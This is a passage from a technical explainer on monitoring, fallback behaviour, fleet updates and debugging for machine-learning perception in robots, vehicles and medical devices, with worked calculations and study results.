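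This guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the calibration pictures and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. Drift breaks this assumption. If the errors follow a normal curve and a knock adds 15 cm to every estimate, the range contains the true distance only about 66% of the time, but its width stays the same and the robot gets no warning.

Lawal and colleagues measured the effect of drift on 12 methods, using seven engineering datasets and ranges meant to contain the right answer 95% of the time. Without drift, the conformal methods' ranges contained it at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. After a severe change, such as hotter weather than any in the training data, the average fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an answer. The effect varies a lot, since one conformal method in the air-quality example still achieved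 86% to 93% each month through the winter.

The twelfth method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input, and declines to answer when it has too few of them. It declined 85% of the time after severe changes. Declining is sensible when inputs are unfamiliar, but the method can't detect when the correct answers for familiar inputs have changed.

The choice of calibration data also matters. For jet engines, Lawal and colleagues compared setting aside whole engines for calibration with setting aside random measurements from all of them. One method's ranges contained the right answer for 96% of measurements from new engines when calibrated on whole engines, but 90% when calibrated on random measurements, because the model had already trained on other measurements from the same engines. The robot's designers should likewise calibrate on whole warehouses left out of training.

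Conformal p-values can also reveal drift. Prinster and colleagues treat monitoring as a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and can multiply it after each example by

$$1 - (p - 0.5)$$

where $p$ is the p-value of the true answer. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bets gain nothing on average. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, so 13 in a row raise it above 100. The chance that wealth ever reaches $c$ without a change is at most $1/c$, so an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

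That bound is much stronger than a false-alarm rate per picture, but it again requires exchangeable data, which consecutive video frames are not. The full method also adapts to mild changes in the inputs instead of raising an alarm for each one. Oda's reimplementation detected one kind of abrupt rule change within 34 to 51 examples, much faster than Oda's own detector, but missed three of five changes in the SEA streams.

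### Eighteen false alarms a minute

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is bad enough to mislead the robot's detector. A monitor catches 95% of bad frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.94\%$$

More than 99 alarms in 100 are false because good frames are so much more common. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 1,800 frames a minute, with about 18 false alarms a minute and one real alarm every six minutes. For even half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one good frame in 10,500.

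Designers can require an alarm on three frames in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would cut their rate to $0.01^3$, or one in a million frames, about one every nine hours. The monitor would still catch 86% of problems that last exactly three frames, if its misses were independent too.

Consecutive frames are not independent, though. A shadow that triggers a false alarm is usually still there a thirtieth of a second later. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 18 false frames a minute form about two episodes, and requiring three in a row removes only about a fifth of them.

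Averaging a score over several frames has the same problem. If the scores of any two frames have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $n$ of them multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

Averaging eight independent frames reduces the random variation (the standard deviation) by 65%, but the reduction is only 9% if the correlation between frames is 0.8. Spacing the frames further apart reduces the correlation but delays the alarm.

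*TRIM* (2026) measured the gain from using more frames in a monitor that reads the internal activity of a 3D object detector. With the alarm set to catch 95% of the problem cases, the false-alarm rate was 82.6% using one frame and 77.4% using eight. Either rate would make the monitor useless on its own, and both are far higher than the 1% in the example above.

Whether an alarm is worth acting on also depends on how much harm an interruption does. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated a break-even point for models that control robot arms. One monitor caught 88% of failures, but acting on its alarms would have helped overall only if its false-alarm rate had been below 1.01%, and the actual rate was 7.25%.

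### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

In April 2026, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor on the same task, finding the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Each kind asks for different information:

- An operating-domain monitor checks whether the device is in the conditions it was designed for, often using other sensors.
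- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data, without using the model.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of a wrong answer in the model's internal features or outputs.

The researchers used synthetic pictures made with Google Earth Studio. Only 64% of the original training pictures showed an aircraft within the specified landing approach, so they removed the rest. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways and used five other runways for validation. The 2,212 test pictures showed 79 new runways, because pictures of the same runway are too alike for a fair test.

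Their operating-domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the permitted approach. The out-of-distribution monitor measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edge detail and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and rejected pictures with extreme values. For the model-scope monitor, the researchers recorded the model's internal features for correct detections, grouped them, and drew a box around each group. The monitor rejected detections whose features fell outside the boxes.

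The detector made an error in 20.2% of the test pictures, meaning that it missed the runway, drew its outline too inaccurately or reported a false runway. The first three columns below are percentages of all pictures, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
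| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| Operating domain and out-of-distribution | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21% |
| Operating domain and model scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27% |
| Out-of-distribution and model scope | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

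Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the pictures the detector had handled correctly. The researchers conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their individual gains.

The last column suggests a less favourable reading, in which only the model-scope monitor did clearly better than rejecting pictures at random. About 20% of randomly rejected pictures would have been errors, and the operating-domain and out-of-distribution monitors hardly improved on that. The gains of two random monitors would also nearly add up. Rejecting as many pictures at random as all three monitors did together would have caught 8.2 points' worth of errors, compared with the monitors' 9.7.

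These figures also show that unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to more errors. The detector was right on 78% of the pictures outside the permitted approach, almost the same as on the whole test set. An operating-domain monitor is still useful there because nobody has guaranteed that the detector will work outside its operating domain.

The researchers then damaged the test pictures in five ways, at three levels of severity. The recorded position and angles stayed the same, so the operating-domain monitor could not notice. Four of the 15 results show the range:

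| Damage | Errors | Caught by out-of-distribution monitor | Correct results it rejected | Errors caught by model-scope monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% |

The out-of-distribution monitor caught every error in noisy pictures, but only by rejecting nearly all the pictures, including the many that the detector handled correctly. That may be acceptable if noise is rare. Under frosted-glass blur it missed most errors, probably because this blur changes the four measured properties less. The model-scope monitor did poorly throughout, and Dario and colleagues suggest this is because the image damage also disturbs the features it relies on. They say all three kinds of monitor still reject too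 many good results for safety-critical use.

### Estimating failures by situation

A monitor that judges one image at a time doesn't show how often the detector fails in fog, or whether there is enough data to estimate that. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) proposes estimating the failure rate separately for each situation, such as "foggy at dawn or dusk". The data can come from running the model in the background without letting it control anything, but someone still has to establish the correct answers.

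If the detector has found $r$ people and missed $s$ in a situation, its estimated chance of finding the next one is

$$E = \frac{r + aW}{r + s + W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r + s + W}$$

Here $a$ is the designers' initial guess, $W$ is how many observations that guess counts as, and $u$ is the remaining uncertainty. With $a = 0.5$ and $W = 2$, the detector starts at 50%, and the guess matters less as data accumulate.

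In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 trials. Herd and colleagues then tested a larger detector, YOLOv12, on a public collection of driving pictures:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimate | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
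| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure of 65.3% looks precise but doesn't show how poor the result is in fog. With only 22 people, the true rate in fog could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, all well below the overall figure. Changing the initial guess from 10% to 90% raises the fog estimate only from 21.7% to 28.3%.

The method also combines the situations into one estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, this again gave 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty of pooling the data, because it accounts for the poorly tested situations. Separate estimates are also useful when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose the warehouse robot misses 1% of people in bright aisles and 5% in dim ones. If dim aisles go from 10% to 50% of its work, the expected miss rate rises from 1.4% to 3%. The designers can calculate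 this before anyone labels a new picture.

If the robot isn't sure which situation it is in, it can divide the evidence between the possible situations. When it is 80% sure that the aisle is dim, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a miss for dim aisles and 0.2 for bright ones. Systematically misidentifying the situation is more harmful. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled clear-weather results as fog, the fog estimate became too optimistic, especially where real data were scarce.

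The method is a poor drift detector because it assumes a fixed failure rate in each situation and never discounts old data. Suppose the robot has found 9,900 people in bright aisles and missed 100, and then a scratched lens raises its miss rate from 1% to 10%. After 100 more people, its estimated success rate has dropped only from 99.0% to 98.9%. A cumulative-sum detector on the same results would react much sooner. The number of situations also multiplies with each added condition, so the robot will never have enough data to assess most of them.

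### Memory, energy and delay on small devices

A monitor has to share the chip's memory with the model it checks. A cumulative sum requires storing only a few numbers, but the Mahalanobis distance requires an inverse covariance matrix, which takes up 262 kilobytes for 256 features in 32-bit numbers. That is negligible on the robot's main chip but too much for a small microcontroller. Storing only each feature's variance takes 1 kilobyte, although the monitor then misses unusual combinations of features.

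*TCUQ* (2025) tested ways to measure a model's uncertainty on two microcontrollers, one with hundreds of kilobytes of working memory and one with tens. Some established methods did not fit. For instance, running five copies of a network to see whether they agree takes five times the computation and usually five times the storage.

A method that fits in memory can still be too slow. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) notes that ODIN, a well-known out-of-distribution score, needs an extra forward pass through the network and a full backward pass, the calculation normally used in training. If the robot's detector takes 30 ms per forward pass and a backward pass takes twice as long, the total is 120 ms, more than the 100 ms between pictures. The paper's method stores only 0.04 MB between pictures and uses features the network has already calculated.

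A monitor can keep learning on a small computer. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes such a monitor for robot-control models. On one processor core of a Jetson Orin Nano, it took a median of 2.18 ms per decision and stored 1 MB. Retraining it on all past labels instead would have needed up to 5.5 MB and pauses of up to 13.8 seconds. In simulation, the monitor raised false alarms on 8% to 9% of successful runs, but on 19% to 37% when several kinds of drift occurred together.

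The energy a check uses is its running time multiplied by the device's power draw. *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026) uses a microcontroller that draws 22.6 milliamps at 3.3 volts, or about 75 milliwatts, so a 2 ms check uses about 0.15 millijoules. Like many such measurements, this leaves out preparing the sensor data, which was done on another computer. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) warns that filtering and feature extraction can account for much of the total delay and energy, and that many published demonstrations report only accuracy.

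## What should a device do after an alarm, and how is it updated safely?

An alarm makes a device safer only if the device then responds more safely than by continuing as before. A fail-safe device moves to a safe state, usually by stopping. A fail-operational device keeps doing its job after a failure, as the Boeing 777's flight controls do by using three channels. A device in degraded operation continues with less capability, for instance at a lower speed.

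Stopping is a safe response for the warehouse robot because it is slow, stands on a flat floor and leaves people room to walk around it. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. A car can stand still safely in a parking space, but not in a live lane, where the driver behind may not expect it. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Do Feedback Loops For AI/ML Devices Really Show?* points out that nobody can hard-reboot a car's logic on a highway, but enough checks could let the car isolate a problem and get off the road. A car that needs 20 seconds to reach the hard shoulder at 100 km/h travels more than 550 metres, and its steering, brakes and perception must keep working for that whole distance.

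Even the robot can create a new hazard by stopping in a bad place, such as across a fire exit.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s and has an emergency brake that slows it at 3 m/s². It takes 100 ms to detect a person and another 10 ms to apply the brake. The distance it needs is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 1.5 \times 0.11 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 3} = 0.165 + 0.375 = 0.54 \text{ m}$$

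If detection slows to 250 ms, the reaction distance grows to 39 cm and the total stopping distance to about 77 cm. The robot would then hit someone standing 60 cm away, whereas at its normal detection speed it would stop 6 cm short. Waiting for confirmation also lengthens the stopping distance. If the robot brakes only after three pictures in a row show a person, the two extra pictures take 200 ms and add 30 cm.

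A robot that detects the slowdown in detection in time can keep working at a lower speed instead of stopping. At 1.18 m/s, about a fifth slower than before, it again needs only 0.54 metres to stop, even though detection still takes 250 ms.

### Returning to normal operation

The robot also needs a rule for ending the fallback. Suppose it scores the clarity of each picture from 0 to 1 and slows down when the score falls below 0.5. Dust on the lens brings the average score to exactly 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between pictures. If the robot speeds up again at 0.5, it will change mode after about half of its pictures, or five times a second.

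If it speeds up only above 0.7, about one picture in 32,000 will reach that score by chance, or roughly one an hour. Requiring 20 such pictures in a row would almost rule out a return by chance. The Simplex pendulum's monitor had a similar gap between its two thresholds.

A stricter threshold for returning to full speed also makes sense because a robot that returns too early may drive at a person it can't see, while one that returns too late only wastes some time. After some failures, such as a brake that responds weakly, a designer would keep the robot stopped until someone has inspected it, even if its scores are good.

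### A forklift with muted sensors

Some devices have the opposite arrangement, in which protection is normally on and a second system may switch it off. NVIDIA describes one for autonomous forklifts that load trailers. A forklift's onboard sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, which makes it move very slowly or stop. Cameras in the building watch the loading area, and AI software tracks the people and the forklift. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, the system mutes the onboard protection. It restores the protection when a worker steps into the area.

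The decision logic on the safety island is a state machine, a fixed set of modes with rules for moving between them. A separate monitor checks the camera feeds for blockages, lost connections and out-of-distribution inputs. If a lamp fails or steam covers a lens, the monitor raises an alarm and the state machine restores the onboard protection until conditions recover, so a false alarm only slows the forklift down.

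Muting creates a new risk, because a worker who walks in while the protection is off depends on two systems. The cameras have to detect the worker so that the onboard protection comes back on, and then the onboard sensors have to detect the worker too. If each misses one worker in 1,000, independently, the forklift fails to respond to about two in 1,000 instead of one. Turning the onboard protection back on also takes time. The exposure is limited because muting applies only inside a trailer with nobody nearby, but a worker hidden behind cargo in the trailer would be a dangerous exception.

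The system discards camera events that arrive too late, so that it always acts on recent information. It can safely discard an old "area clear" message, but not an old "worker entered" message, unless the delay itself restores the onboard protection. One solution is to make the permission to mute expire after, say, half a second unless the cameras renew it. The protection would then switch back on whenever a message was lost or late.

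TÜV Rheinland has inspected the forklift example as a safety concept. NVIDIA gives no measurements of how often the cameras miss a worker or how quickly the protection returns.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

Many designs have only one fallback, an emergency stop. In April 2026, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, proposed a series of milder responses for automated cars, with stopping near the end:

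| Problem | Response |
| --- | --- |
| AI models disagree about an object close to the car | The car leaves the inconsistent model out when it combines their results |
| The scene contains something unlike the training data | The car switches to a simpler lidar system that uses no AI |
| The car can't continue safely | It makes a controlled or emergency stop |
| The onboard system can't resolve the problem | A remote operator changes the driving mode, stops the car, drives it remotely or sends someone to it |

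The first check covers only a zone around the car that changes with its speed, steering angle and braking distance. Without this limit, harmless disagreements about distant objects would trigger constant alarms. The simpler lidar system groups nearby points into clusters and applies fixed rules about their shapes, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian.

Whenever either monitor raises an alarm, the car also records its sensor data and the models' outputs, which engineers can use for retraining. Recording everything would be impractical because the researchers' sensors produce about 33 GB per kilometre. But recording only when there is an alarm omits the cases engineers most need, in which the models miss an object and neither monitor raises an alarm.

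The researchers tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first test, they attached a poster of a car to a box and put it in the road. The camera model classified the box as a truck, the lidar model assigned it to no vehicle class, and the car made an emergency stop. With only two models, the car could not use a majority vote to choose which one to exclude.

In the second test, a person lay in the road. The training data contained no pedestrians in that position, so the monitor reported an anomaly and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the model with the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This shows that the recording process works, but the researchers repeated the same kind of scene they had trained on, so the result is weak evidence that the model would recognise people lying in other positions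 or places.

Both tests ended in an emergency stop, and the researchers have not yet tested the switch to the simpler lidar system. One reason to test it carefully is that a person lying in the road doesn't form an upright cylinder, so the fixed shape rules might fail in the same situation that made the car stop relying on AI.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*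 (2025) adds that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, though Waymo's explanation mentions only the backlog.

According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

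Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so this example of how quickly a queue of requests can grow uses invented numbers. Suppose 20 operators take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. The cars normally send 10 requests a minute and hardly wait. If a power cut raises this to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has 600 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes.

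Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was young, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Requesting help is a reasonable fallback for a single car, but the power cut caused many cars to need help for the same reason, so the fallback suffered a common-cause failure. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

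Waymo has since changed the fallback. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo's director of product management as saying that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars don't need to contact remote staff at traffic lights that have lost power. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions, and the message has to reach cars while mobile networks may be failing. A flood or an earthquake could still fill the queue with other kinds of questions.

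A second mass stoppage followed on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some standing in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but GDN Online says some passengers hesitated to get out because of the traffic. Police blamed a "system failure", and Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation. It is unclear whether the cars stopped by design or lost the ability to drive, but in either case they did not reach a safe state.

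### Updating a fleet

An update that corrects a bad fallback or a weak detector in every device at once can also introduce a new error in all of them, so the maker needs ways to find errors before most of the fleet has the new version.

The maker first has to know which sensors and software each device has. A thousand warehouse robots with three kinds of camera, two kinds of lidar and four software versions can have 24 configurations. Raik Brinkmann explained in Semiconductor Engineering that after a sensor upgrade, newer systems send back different data from older ones, so the maker has to track what each device has. Otherwise, engineers might train a detector on pictures from the new camera and send it to robots that still have the old camera.

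With those records, engineers can replay stored sensor data from each configuration through the old and new models. Suppose they replay 10,000 encounters with people, and the old model misses 100 while the new one misses 80. The new model is better overall, but it may have fixed 60 of the old misses and missed 40 people the old model detected. Engineers should examine those 40 misses, especially if most come from robots with the old camera. As with other recordings, a replay can't show how the new model's actions would have changed what happened next.

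The new model can then run on working robots in shadow mode, where it receives live pictures but only the old model controls the robot. A hundred robots that work eight hours a day take 28.8 million pictures, far too many for anyone to label. If the two models disagree on one picture in 10,000, people need to check only those 2,880. Shadow mode doesn't reveal the people whom both models miss. The new model also competes for memory bandwidth on the robot's chip, so the maker has to check that it doesn't delay the old one.

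In a staged release, a few robots run the new model first. A smaller first stage limits the harm from a faulty update but takes longer to expose the problem. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots, each working 20 hours a day, and an update causes one dangerous error per 1,000 robot-hours. Installing it on every robot would cause about 20 errors on the first day. Ten robots would take 15 days to reach 3,000 robot-hours, which gives a 95% chance of at least one error, and would cause about three on average in that time.

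Rollback means returning to the previous version. A robot can keep the old software in a separate part of its storage and restart with it if the new version fails its checks. The robot should install and test updates at its charging station, not in an aisle. Rollback can fail if something else has changed in the meantime. For example, the old model may not work with a new camera that technicians fitted along with the update.

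*What Do Feedback Loops For AI/ML Devices Really Show?* argues that devices that adapt in use have no single baseline for updates, so some may need a partial reset after each patch. This is less of a problem for most deployed models, which stay fixed, but robots running the same model still differ in calibration and stored maps. After an update, a robot might keep its map and recalibrate its camera.

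Brinkmann proposes a digital twin of the fleet, a set of computer models that match the devices in use. Engineers can simulate an update on the twin before they upload it. For the 1,000 robots, they could test all 24 configurations, each with the calibration and maps of real robots. But the twin's accuracy depends on its records. If a forklift knocked a robot's camera crooked yesterday and nobody reported it, the twin still models the camera as straight.

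### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission, which slows improvements to a model.

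A predetermined change control plan avoids this by getting approval for specific changes in advance. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), follows a first final version from December 2024. The three parts of a plan describe the intended changes, set out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

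The FDA's December 2024 version lists suitable changes, such as retraining on new data of the same type or supporting another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use. The plan has to state whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether all devices will get the same version or some will adapt to a particular hospital. If a new version fails the plan's tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records it and doesn't release the version. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission.

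The guidance also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest one. Suppose the maker accepts any version whose detection rate is no more than two percentage points below that of the previous version. Five updates could each pass this test and together lower the rate by ten points. A comparison with the original would reveal the decline.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second adds a network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the system uses the original model.

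The researchers, some of them from the company that makes Fibresolve, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, whose data they had kept out of training. The plan required evidence that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse. The new version found 44.6% of the patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for the old version, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the others, compared with 86.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection rates ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the new version passed but may not be an improvement.

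The two versions disagreed on only about 10 patients, and the published percentages imply that the new one was right on about eight of them and the old one on about two. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but if a company tested many versions on them, one might pass by luck. There is much less evidence for the fallback, because only 29 patients lacked the lung measurement and only eight of those had the disease.

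Few makers have adopted these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), it found plans for 43 of them (5.4%), and 72% of those plans publicly reported all the elements the researchers looked for. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (17%), but the two studies counted different sets of devices. Dabek and colleagues suspect that barriers not yet identified are limiting adoption.

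Generative AI devices, which can give different answers to the same question, are harder to fit into a fixed plan. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate them. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper is not guidance, and that it suggests shadow deployment as one way to confirm a device's performance.

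## How much can engineers see of what the algorithm is doing?

Suppose the warehouse robot hits a crouching worker. Its maker will want to know what the robot did in the seconds before the collision and which version of the network it was running. Engineers will also ask why that network didn't report a person, and whether anyone can prove that a corrected version will never make the same mistake. Each question needs different tools. A complete log might record that the detector gave the worker a confidence of only 0.12, but not why.

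### Logs and on-chip trace

A log is a timed record of what the robot's software received, calculated and did. Designers mostly have to decide what to leave out. An uncompressed colour picture of 1,280 × 720 pixels takes up 2.8 MB, so ten a second fill about 100 GB an hour. The detector's results take up only 4.3 MB an hour if it reports five objects per picture and describes each with six 4-byte numbers. A common compromise is to keep all the results but only the last 30 seconds of pictures, in a buffer of about 830 MB. The robot keeps overwriting the buffer until a collision or emergency stop, which stops the overwriting and preserves the pictures.

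To replay the incident, engineers need the exact picture the network received, after any cropping and resizing, and a record of the model version and calibration. They can then run the same network on the same picture. If the network misses the worker again, the cause is probably a model error. If it finds the worker, they should suspect a hardware fault. Differences in the last few digits of the output are normal, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time.

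On-chip trace is more detailed. A circuit beside the CPU core records which way the program went at each branch, and engineers use the program's code to reconstruct the full sequence of instructions. Tracing barely disturbs the program's timing, but it produces a lot of data. At one bit per instruction, a core that executes a billion instructions a second generates 125 MB a second, so engineers usually trace short periods. A trace can show that the detector was late because it was waiting for another task. It is much less useful for explaining a wrong answer, because a typical network performs almost the same multiplications and additions for every picture, with only the numbers changing, so the trace looks much the same whether the network detects a worker or misses one.

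Tony Chan Carusone, chief technology officer of Alphawave Semi, told Semiconductor Engineering that more information about data flow is generally better, provided that collecting it doesn't reduce performance or increase power use. He was talking about data centres, but the same applies to a robot. Engineers can't get some information at all. For example, the DGX Spark's firmware doesn't expose memory-bandwidth counts.

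### What the device actually runs

The network on the robot's chip is a converted copy of the one that engineers trained. For their motor-control network, Scholz and colleagues limit the total error from importing the model, reducing the precision of its numbers, simplifying it and generating code:

$$E_{\text{import}} + E_{\text{precision}} + E_{\text{simplify}} + E_{\text{code}} \le E_{\text{allowed}}$$

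The limit of 0.017 corresponds to an error of 1° in the rotor's position. The measured mean squared error was 0.0000029, so a typical error was about 0.0017, a tenth of the limit.

A low average doesn't rule out occasional large errors. Every error above 0.017 adds at least 0.00029 to the sum of squares, so up to 1% of outputs could exceed the limit without raising the average above the measured value. In a controller that runs 10,000 times a second, that would be 100 outputs a second. A designer would also want to know the largest error. Scholz and colleagues assumed that generating the code added no error, although this step typically relies on libraries written for the specific chip.

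Converting a network to lower-precision numbers can also ruin its accuracy. In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019), Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues at Qualcomm converted MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers. Its accuracy fell from 71.7% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

The cause was the spacing between the numbers that 8 bits can represent. Suppose one group of weights in a layer ranges from −100 to 100, and another from −0.3 to 0.3. If the whole layer shares one scale with 255 steps, each step is about 0.78, so every weight in the second group rounds to zero. The researchers rescaled the groups to similar ranges before converting them. Multiplying the second group by 100 and dividing the next layer's matching weights by 100 leaves the original network's answers unchanged,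 but the small weights no longer round to zero. With this and a correction for average rounding errors, the 8-bit version reached about 71%.

Any test would reveal a drop in accuracy to 0.1%. A subtler conversion error might make the detector miss different people without changing its overall accuracy, so engineers need to compare the original and converted versions picture by picture, as they would for an update.

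Closed vendor software makes the cause of a difference harder to find. A compiler may merge several layers into one operation, which removes the intermediate results that engineers would compare. Patrick Donnelly of the chip-design company Expedera told Semiconductor Engineering that his company can check a customer's model layer by layer to find where its accuracy departs from the original, but that much of this looks like a black box to end users.

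Frank Schirrmeister of Arteris, which sells on-chip networks, said in the same article that chip designers already work this way with licensed processor cores. They don't see every signal inside, so they verify the results. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a person detector has no specification of the right result for each input, as a processor core does for each instruction.

### How heat maps are made

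A heat map colours the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If $s(x)$ is the score for "person" and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, the map shows

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A gradient saliency map shows how strongly the network's score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The computer can calculate this for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. But if a helmet is so recognisable that the score is already near its maximum, slightly altering the helmet hardly changes the score, so the map may leave the helmet dark even though the score depends on it.

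Occlusion avoids this problem by covering one part of the picture at a time. If a grey square over the helmet lowers the confidence from 0.93 to 0.40, the helmet mattered. Dividing a 1,280 × 720 picture into squares of 40 pixels takes 576 runs of the network, or about 17 seconds at 30 ms each, so the method is suited to the laboratory. The grey squares also make the pictures unlike any in the training data, which can change the confidence for reasons unrelated to the helmet.

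Grad-CAM, another widely used method, works with the network's later layers. These contain feature maps, coarse grids that record where the network found a certain pattern. Let $A^k$ be feature map $k$, and let $\alpha_k$ be the average gradient of the score with respect to the numbers in it. The heat map is

$$M = \mathrm{relu}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are two feature maps, with $\alpha$ values of 0.6 and −0.2. At a place where they contain 5 and 1, the heat map gets 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. Where they contain 0 and 4, the sum is −0.8 and the heat map gets zero.

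All of these methods explain a score, which makes it harder to explain why the detector missed someone. The engineer has to select the place where the worker was and check what influenced the "person" score there. The map then shows which parts of the image influenced the score, but not which features of those parts mattered. A bright patch over a jacket could be due to its colour, outline or reflective strips.

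### Do heat maps help people find errors?

A heat map can look convincing without depending much on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The network could no longer recognise anything, so its heat maps should have changed completely. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that gave sharper images, produced nearly the same maps even after they randomised the later layers. It behaved much like an edge detector, which outlines objects without identifying them.

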